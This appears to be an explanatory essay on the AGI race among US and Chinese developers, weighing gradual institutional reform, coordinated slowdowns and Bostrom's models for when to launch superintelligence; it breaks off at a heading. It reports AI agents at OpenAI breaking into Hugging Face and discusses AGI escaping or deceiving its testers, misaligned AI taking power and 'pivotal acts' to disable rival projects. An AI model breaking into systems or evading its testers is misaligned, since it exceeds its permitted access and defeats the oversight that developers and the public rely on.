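# The race to build AGI first, and whether slowing down to fix institutions makes it worse

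## What the race to AGI is and who is in it

The race to AGI is the competition among a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the governments behind them, to build artificial general intelligence first. Some of the participants now say the race is going too fast. It isn't obvious that slowing down would help. Laws and regulators need time to catch up, but a developer that gives them time may let a competitor build AGI first.

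Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people in almost every field. The companies racing to build AGI define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives as a system with the full range of cognitive abilities. In September 2026 leaders at OpenAI were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, while Hassabis had said in July that it could be three or four years away, according to Ara's *What is artificial general intelligence* (2026).

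Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which speeds up progress. In its full form, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. No company has got that far, but a partial version is already routine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

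In a race dynamic, each competitor goes faster or takes more risk because it expects the others to. This can happen even if none of them wants to go faster. Employees of several leading AI companies wrote in a 2026 statement, which Clark reprinted, that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### The competitors and what they say they want

Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as four top American companies. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the American industry, lists the same four and notes that Elon Musk's xAI has merged with SpaceX. Meta is also competing.

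Google DeepMind has been in the race the longest. Hassabis says in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to be the first company to build AGI, and to use it mainly on scientific problems. He sold the company to Google in 2014 for less than he thought it was worth because Google had the computing power to help him build AGI sooner. The sale led to the next competitor, OpenAI, which Fortune says Musk and Sam Altman set up because they feared that Google would have a monopoly.

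OpenAI is a clear example of the race dynamic. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes how that mission turned into a need to keep up. Around 2017 the company concluded that progress came from computing power. It sought far more than it had planned, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". Pachocki now gives the same reason for steering OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, although he says in the same essay that he does not think researchers should collectively be greatly accelerating AI research.

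Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. The company aims to build carefully and succeed commercially, and hopes that rivals will start to compete on safety. In an earlier essay, which Semafor summarised in January, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies.

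The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, whose domestic rivals include ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI comes before maximum profit and that the company will probably keep its most advanced models open-source, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). He also said the main gap with the United States is computing power, not know-how. A fuller transcript of the meeting, Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, describes a route to AGI much like the American one, with AI agents first, then models that keep learning after training, then models that improve themselves, and finally robots.

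The US and Chinese governments treat the race as a matter of national power. "We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios. He argued that China would not pause either, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. The US also restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), China has spent the year closing the gap, building a rival body for AI governance and betting on open-source models. China appears to be seeking influence over the rules as much as over the technology.

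Hardly any of these competitors names profit as its purpose, and a reader may well be suspicious. In *AI*, a late-November scoreboard of the two leading start-ups, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion. When Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a rhetorical play ahead of the company's share listing, Outlook Business reported. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for that listing only days before. However, Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, a statement that goes against his company's commercial interest. Martin argues, more usefully, that even if the companies sincerely want to slow down,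 the markets reward them for not doing so. A competitor can have both a noble aim and a commercial one, and both give it a reason to stay ahead.

### Whether it is a race at all

Competition is a race, in the sense used here, only if there is a prize for being first that the runner-up can't get by arriving a little later. Two bakeries on one street compete, but they aren't racing, because the one that comes second still sells bread. The prize gives developers a reason to hurry, and the race becomes dangerous when hurrying makes their products less safe, for instance because a developer cuts short its tests to release a model before a rival does. If hurrying didn't reduce safety, it would do little harm, and customers would get better products sooner.

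In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that AI offers such a prize. He argued that electricity, the car and the computer made some inventors and founders rich but left the balance of power between countries roughly where it was, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. He thought AI was closer to the stealth bomber, since a country that is behind has a slightly worse aircraft. If so, a country two years behind in AI would use a somewhat weaker model for two years.

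Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the old examples were in fact races. One pointed out that the American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, which included both world wars, and that in the second the German army had more horses than trucks, unlike the Americans. Others replied that Germany lost because it was short of oil and factories, not because it lacked a better engine. Alexander's claim is weaker than it first looks, since a lead that fades after fifty years can still matter a great deal to the people who live through them. But it is also hard to tell how much of a country's advantage comes from leading in a technology and how much from already being rich.

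Alexander allowed one exception, and the rest of the debate depends on it. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly at some threshold, whoever crosses that threshold first gains a lead that the others cannot easily close.

A hypothetical example shows how a small lead could grow. Two developers each make one month of progress per month, and one is six months ahead. Once a developer's AI reaches a certain level, it can take over the research and make progress ten times as fast. In the six months between the leader reaching that level and its rival doing so, the leader makes progress that would previously have taken five years. The rival then speeds up too and stays six calendar months behind, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the old pace. If that is enough to overcome all opposition, the leader has what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

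The exception depends on the factor of ten. In 2023 Alexander doubted that figure, because computing power often limits AI research and faster thinking does not produce more chips. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It says the overall pace depends on whichever parts have not sped up, and its own engineers now generate code faster than people can review it. The six-month lead also shrinks if a rival can copy or steal the leader's work. Still, the exception seems much less exotic than it did in 2023. By April 2025 Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario built around an intelligence explosion, and in *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025) he treated a jump to superintelligence within about a year, from better algorithms alone, as a real possibility. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps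 to build the next generation of AI. This does not prove that a threshold exists, but it makes the comparison with electricity hard to rely on.

On Alexander's argument, a takeoff that fast also gives the winner no time to correct the faults of one generation of AI before the next arrives, so the winner probably loses control of what it has built. He complained that people were inconsistent, dismissing safety because AI was just another technology and then refusing any delay because America had to win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) grants that developers are plainly behaving as if they were in a race, but argues that going fast may not be good for them even on selfish grounds. If she is right, the danger comes from competitors believing that they would benefit from winning, whether or not they would.

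### What "slowing down" and "fixing institutions" mean

People use "slowing down" for at least three different things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from mixing them up.

In a one-sided slowdown, one developer or country slows while its rivals are free to continue. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such steps can slow a developer less than they seem to. When new security rules then restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, the computing power going to Astra fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that its researchers had made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

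In a coordinated slowdown, the leading developers limit their speed together without stopping. Amodei calls this pacing the frontier. Training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Several heads of rival companies backed the general idea in September 2026. A moratorium is an agreed or enforced halt to building AI above some level. People use the word "pause" for all three, so Bessent's refusal to pause does not directly contradict Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do the same.

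"Fixing institutions" means gradually changing, by lawful and accepted means, the laws, regulators, courts, treaties and company rules that check power. A modest example is a company letting outside assessors work inside its offices. A more ambitious one comes from *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary. The difficulty is that political institutions move slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

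Whether slowing down to fix institutions makes the race worse depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and a government needs a year to set up an inspectorate that can stop dangerous training. If only A stops for that year, B catches up after four months and ends the year eight months ahead. The inspectors then face a new leader, possibly a less careful one, so slowing down may well have made things worse. If both companies drop to half speed, A keeps its lead and the inspectors have six months' worth of AI progress to catch up with instead of twelve. Under a moratorium they have none, provided no third company continues in secret. But A and B might spend the year stockpiling chips, creating an overhang (unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump once the halt ends).

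There are three positions on whether slowing down to fix institutions makes the race worse. Defenders of gradual reform argue that abandoning it turns the race into a contest for total control. Those who favour speed argue that delay causes deaths and lets worse actors take the lead, so development should go as fast as safety allows. Advocates of pacing want all the leading developers to slow down together so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

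## The case for gradual reform: giving up on it invites a contest for total control

Defenders of gradual reform mostly accept that governments are slow and that much of the public has lost faith in them, but worry about what people will do after giving up on reform. No single author sets out the whole argument, so the version below combines claims from several writers, who would not all accept every step.

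1. Existing institutions, however flawed, are what limits anyone's power.
2. People who think reform is hopeless look for a technology that lets them bypass those institutions, and AGI is the obvious candidate.
3. This technology gives the largest reward to whoever gets it first. Groups distrust each other's values, so all of them rush.
4. The winner can impose its will on everyone else, and has good reason to stop the others from catching up.
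5. Speed therefore decides who rules, and everyone else has no say in it.

A group that sincerely wants to cure diseases or defend democracy can follow the same steps as a would-be dictator.

### What institutions hold back, and why people give up on them

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a broad version of step 1 in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*. He argues that the world works as well as it does because people painstakingly built institutions that improved it. Sudden disruption usually does harm, he says, because there are far more ways to make a complex system worse than better. He compares such disruption to taking a sledgehammer to a factory. He accepts that some upheavals were good, such as extending rights to new groups, but says people deliberately steered those towards improvement.

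*Liberty by design* argues that governments, companies and armies need people to do the work, and those people can refuse or leave. A commander who wants to fire on civilians needs soldiers who will do it. The essay's claim that most soldiers never would is too confident, since Chinese troops did so in Beijing in June 1989. But the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building. A commander with a fully automated army would not face such refusals. Step 1 therefore holds up well, and AGI could weaken this check on power even if nobody set out to bypass it.

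Step 2 is the temptation to use a technology that needs nobody's agreement. *The future and its friends* argues that reforming institutions and building new ones from scratch both get harder as a civilisation grows older and richer. If so, someone who has given up on reform can't expect much from founding new institutions either, and such a technology looks very attractive.

Aguirre calls today's governance slow, distrusted and often captured by special interests, but writes in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that this is "not a reason to abandon" it. He wants people to build AI tools that they can control and use some of them to repair institutions, for instance by tracing where a piece of information came from or by mediating disputes between groups. He would also keep AGI and superintelligence off limits for now. His programme therefore requires a moratorium as well as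 gradual reform, and it depends on institutions changing quickly enough to be of use.

### Pivotal acts

The plainest example of step 2 is the "pivotal act", an idea that some people worried about AI risk have put forward. In the version that matters here, one team builds a safe AGI and uses it to shut down every other AGI project in the world, by force if necessary. The team might hack into rivals' computers, destroy their chips or threaten to do so. The reasoning is that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that another project will eventually build one unless the first team to build a safe AGI stops the others.

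Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Somebody may have to stop dangerous projects, but it needn't be the team that built the AGI. Well before AGI arrives, a company's systems will probably do things that surprise people outside it. The company can demonstrate these abilities to governments, which can then regulate every developer, including the company itself. The international organisation that Altman and Pachocki want would have this kind of power. A public body that can lawfully shut down a runaway AI is very different from a company that decides on its own to take that role.

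The plan also does damage before anyone carries it out. The team has to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. These people will find it hard to cooperate with other companies, and may start to distrust each other as the team grows. Once the AGI works, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. The plan is hard to keep secret, because staff change jobs and talk. A rival that hears of it has reason to fear an attack on its own data centres, and so a stronger reason to finish first, which speeds up the race the plan was supposed to end.

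This applies most clearly to a team that really has such a plan, and the leading companies' publicly stated aims do not include one. But a rival can't easily tell what a company would do with AGI, and the company may not know either.

### Whether distrust justifies hurrying

Aguirre thinks a race to AGI can end in only four ways. The competitors could stop, either because they agree to or because someone makes them. One side could build AGI and then stop the others. The competitors could destroy each other's ability to continue. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time.

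His reasoning about a single winner supports step 4. Getting AGI first is not enough to win, because others will soon get it too unless the leader stops them. Other governments would see this coming, and Keep The Future Human predicts they would try to steal the technology or destroy it, first by sabotage and perhaps eventually by war. Better safety engineering might prevent an uncontrolled AGI, which would threaten everyone, but an AGI that one country controls would still threaten that country's adversaries.

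Aguirre overstates the danger when he concludes that, unless the competitors stop, the race will end either in a catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. He expects hostile powers with similar AI to fight, but Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have not used them on each other. He finds some hope in the same history, because towards the end of the Cold War the two sides came to see that neither could win a nuclear war and agreed to reduce their arsenals.

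The physicist Max Tegmark wants governments to reach the same understanding about AGI. *The Hopium Wars* distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. Tegmark considers the AGI race a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He opposes the "entente" strategy, in which a group of democracies would try to take a clear lead in AI. He argues that it virtually guarantees that China will race as well, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

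If Tegmark is right, distrust stops being a reason to hurry. A country that fears its rival's values has a strong motive to win an arms race, but in a suicide race neither side gets to impose its values on anyone. A country gains little by dropping out alone, because it still loses if its rival builds AGI, so it needs the rival to stop too. The distinction also depends on whether developers learn to control AGI before they build it. If they do, the suicide race becomes an arms race again and step 3 applies in full.

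*We're all in this together* rejects the political argument. It claims that the future depends little on power and politics, and almost entirely on which of two engineering problems people solve first. In its account, everyone dies if people learn to build superintelligence before they learn to build an aligned one, meaning one with the goals they intend it to have, and otherwise everyone gets utopia. It describes the people making the bad outcome more likely as confused rather than evil. If this is right, it hardly matters who wins, and the sensible response is to explain the danger to those people.

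A theocracy and a secular democracy would not build the same utopia, and many people would find the other side's version unbearable. An aligned AGI may do exactly what its owner wants, which is what the owner's enemies fear. Under gradual reform, groups keep negotiating and the balance of power shifts a little at a time, so nobody has to accept another group's final design. People can also undo a bad decision later, which may not be possible once one group has won.

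### Whether a country should race because its rival might

The most careful argument against racing is *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). It opposes the view that a country, usually the United States, should make speed its main goal in AI so that it gets AGI first. This view rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security and prosperity depend on who controls it, and someone else is racing or likely to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant all four but argue that racing is still a mistake.

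The paper models the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for one of the countries. The first row gives the view the paper argues against, and the later rows show how the paper's arguments change it.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
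| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that a winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

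The second row takes account of five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race makes more likely:

- A misaligned AGI takes power from people.
- Whoever controls an aligned AGI uses it to dominate others.
- A country that is about to lose starts a war to prevent it.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until society can no longer cope.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they can't take it back.

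Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the first of these. The others need political agreements, laws and time for people to adjust, and no advance in machine learning will give the loser of a race a reason not to start a war. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for voters and legislators to know what to regulate. Even a developer that solved alignment would therefore still need working institutions, which is probably the best argument for gradual reform.

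Racing also weakens technical safety work. Many safety methods are tests that warn developers when a system has become dangerous, and a warning is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before a stronger one replaces it. That assumes the race doesn't lead to extra safety work. They think it reduces safety work, because developers use their people and AI systems to get ahead.

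These dangers alone make the trap worse without changing what a country should do. In the second row, racing against a rival that races now brings only 1, but holding back still brings 0. Doubting that a winner could dominate doesn't get a country out of the trap either. In the third row, racing no longer brings any advantage over a rival that holds back, but it is still the safer choice if the rival might race.

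In the last row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that countries which hold back together can agree on safety rules, share research on preventing misuse and check each other's compliance, which may also make war less likely. Each country now does best by holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that other researchers have called AGI a trust dilemma of this kind, and argues that the right choice depends on how large the winner's advantage is, how costly uncontrolled superintelligence would be, how far apart the competitors are and how uncertain the technology is.

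Changing only that 3 to a 5 in the first row is enough to make the game a stag hunt, because 5 is better than the 4 a country gets by winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on mutual restraint being better for a country than beating its rival. A government that thinks victory would bring permanent safety from an authoritarian enemy might well disagree.

Distrust matters even if the game is a stag hunt. The numbers in the table are only meant to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real quantities shows the effect. In the last row, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Suppose it thinks a world run by the rival would be terrible, and scores holding back alone at minus 6 instead of 0. It should then hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. Enmity can therefore keep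 two countries racing even if both would prefer to stop. Enmity here means how much worse a competitor thinks it is for a rival to win safely than to win itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They say no real rival is like that, because what one country does affects the other. A country that races because it expects its rival to race persuades the rival that racing is necessary, which can make the prediction come true. A country that holds back can still offer an agreement or threaten to interfere with the rival's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about such threats, which could end with missiles aimed at a data centre, and are much more confident about cooperation.

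In 2025 they also argued that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to use. Bessent's refusal to pause makes that judgement look weaker. But he refused because he expected China to carry on, and such expectations can start a race that nobody wanted.

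They set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than living in a world that a rival dominates, although it would help their case. If so, "both race" should score below 0, and a country should hold back even if its rival was certain to race, provided that holding back made a catastrophe less likely. It might not do so if the rival carried on just as recklessly alone.

### Racing for profit, and the cautious winner

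The obvious weakness in step 2 is that people can race to make money without having lost faith in reform. Aguirre himself writes that many of those developing AGI want money, power or both. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies choosing between speed and safety, and find that such a race can happen. Below a certain market size, the companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they can expect to lose from achieving it. Racing can still be rational because a company that expects its rivals to build AGI anyway faces much of the danger whether or not it takes part, and taking part at least gives it a chance of the prize.

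The race in this model starts without anyone despairing of parliaments or courts, so despair is not a necessary cause. The founding of OpenAI suggests the same, since fear of a Google monopoly is distrust of a competitor, which belongs to step 3. But the reply also helps the reformers, because if ordinary commercial incentives are enough to start a race, someone has to change those incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that regulating resources, helping companies make commitments and having a cautious public developer enter the market can each improve outcomes in some circumstances. Giving up on reform would mean giving up on all of these. Step 2 should therefore be that despair removes a restraint on the race, whatever started it.

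A different reply accepts most of the argument but denies that the outcome would be bad. The winner might be cautious and decent. It could use its lead to block reckless projects, protect other countries from attack and share the benefits, while otherwise leaving people alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the hope that a liberal democracy with a decisive advantage would not interfere much with other states. A winner with a reason to stop its rivals may still choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control.

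The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later. It did not trust the Americans to give up their weapons, and American restraint did not persuade it to stop. A country that plans to win the race to AGI and then behave well faces the same difficulty, because its rivals must decide what to do before they can see how it behaves. They would also have to trust its future leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people may prevent the misuse of AGI for some time and then fail when the actors or institutions change. An American president normally serves at most eight years, but a decisive advantage could last much longer.

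Aguirre doubts there would be a human winner. He thinks uncontrolled AI would take power away from whoever built it, and calls the contest between the United States and China "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". If he is wrong and the winner does stay in control, a kind winner would be better than a cruel one, and far better than extinction. But step 5 would still be true, since nobody else would have chosen the winner.

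Step 4 is the least certain part of the argument. If AGI turns out to be like electricity or the car, as Astral Codex Ten suggested it might, there is no total control to fight over and step 5 fails. But then losing the race would not be a disaster, and a country could take the time to fix its institutions. If AGI does let the winner dominate, speed would decide who rules. Governments have to act before they know which is true, and the belief alone that a rival could dominate them gives them a reason to hurry, sabotage the rival's projects or start a war.

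## The case for moving as fast as safety allows

Fear of a rival is one reason to hurry. People who favour speed also argue that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed, because it might cure fatal diseases and perhaps ageing itself.

A developer that wants to move as fast as safety allows delays a release for as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lost time, then releases, whereas one that wants to move as fast as possible drops any safety test that would cause a delay.

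Hardly anyone openly defends going as fast as possible. President Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, came closest in September 2026, when they defended minimal regulation after the heads of the leading American companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Even Trump accepted that the country could put up guardrails, though he thought critics were warning of "things that won't happen". Amodei took the more careful position, that developers should move as fast as safety allows, in January 2026, months before he called on the leading ones to slow down together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest argument for this position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Many readers were surprised that he now saw a case for hurrying, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had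 helped to make the dangers of AI a serious subject.

### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom counts these deaths as part of the harm of waiting. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay loses as many lives, on average, as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. On a simple count of lives, a year of safety work is therefore worth the delay if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but not if it cuts the risk only to 9.5%.

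That means many people would die because of a delay, though 62 million is probably too high. The figure is right only if superintelligence would prevent nearly every death and the treatments would reach everyone. More than a million people still die of tuberculosis each year, decades after doctors learned to cure it, mostly because they are poor.

### The surgery comparison and the 97% figure

Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease will probably do so within months. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use. Someone playing Russian roulette can put the gun down and be safe, but the patient has no safe option. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

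He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, people who might be born later don't count, so human extinction is bad only because it kills those alive when it happens.

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, they have 1,400 years if all goes well, but there is a probability P that it kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if

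(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any P below about 97%.

The 40 years come from subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

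The limit depends much more on the second figure than on the first. Raising the first to 50 years lowers the limit only to 96%, but if superintelligence added just 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, though nobody has yet stopped ageing in humans.

The result also depends on everyone getting the longer life. If only one person in a hundred did, and the others kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to 25%. The other ninety-nine would be worse off with any risk. A winner who controlled superintelligence would decide who got the treatments, so the danger of total control also weakens the argument for speed. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people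 would gain most.

### How long to wait

The later models are about when to launch, since launching now and never launching are not the only options. In the first, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Everyone also has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so people have an average of 40 years left.

If launching AGI now carries a 50% risk of death, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it to 45%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would bring a gain of just under 2 points and a loss of about 2, so it is better to launch then.

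Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time t is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which the risk falls. For a risk that falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A result of zero or less means launching at once. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

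| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses steadily but fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. An uncomfortable consequence is that the worse developers are at safety research, the more danger they should accept. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the formula favours launching at any risk below 69%.

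The model also exaggerates how many people die while they wait. Its death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the real one of 0.75%. Most people die old, but the model spreads deaths evenly across all ages. Putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 years to about 20. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait goes from 8 months to about 11 years. The right answers are somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older. But the shortest waits in the table come largely from this simplification, so they are not a sound guide to policy.

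### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three assumptions that change the answer. First, he applies a 3% discount rate, so each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before. Second, he assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today. Third, he assumes that extra years are worth less to people who already have many, which makes them more cautious. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

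In the table below, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, not falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | At once | At once |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | Never |
| Life twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once | At once |
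| Extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | At once |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the added years of life would come centuries from now. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the simplest model from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the best date, but that delays should still usually be modest. That is fair for the second column, where the wait stays between 7 and 11 years. It is much less convincing for the third, where the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again. Nobody knows the risk today or how fast it is falling, so nobody can use the models to set a date. The models do show that, if only people now alive count, a high risk is not by itself a reason never to build superintelligence.

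The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing by waiting another year. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

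A medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting. If other research were about to slow ageing by 90%, people could reasonably wait perhaps 50 years for a much safer launch. Bostrom works out the effects of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely one is. That is a serious gap in an argument about what people lose by waiting, since ordinary AI tools might help produce one.

### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

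Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once developers have AGI, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, by 25% over the following year, and slowly after that. The risk falls by nearly half in those first 16 months, which would take more than twelve years at the earlier rate. The best pause between having AGI and fully deploying it is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

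Hurrying towards AGI can then be safer for people alive today, because it brings forward the period when safety work achieves most. If someone in this scenario could speed up development at will, and the risk today was 20% or 50%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than if AGI arrived on schedule and nobody paused. At a risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps.

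Developers could also run tests during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch. If the developer in the same scenario doesn't know at first how dangerous its AGI is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because a system that keeps passing can launch sooner. Testing doesn't help if the people in charge ignore a failed test.

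The burst of progress is an assumption, and Bostrom's percentages are only illustrative. The assumption is reasonable, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a drawing of one. But the models put all the danger at launch, as if a developer could safely keep an AGI in its laboratory for a year while studying it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having launched a superintelligence. If an AGI can escape or deceive its testers, the dangerous period begins before the pause does, and reaching it early with poor safety methods would be a mistake.

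The plan also needs someone who can pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his models.

### How a pause can do harm

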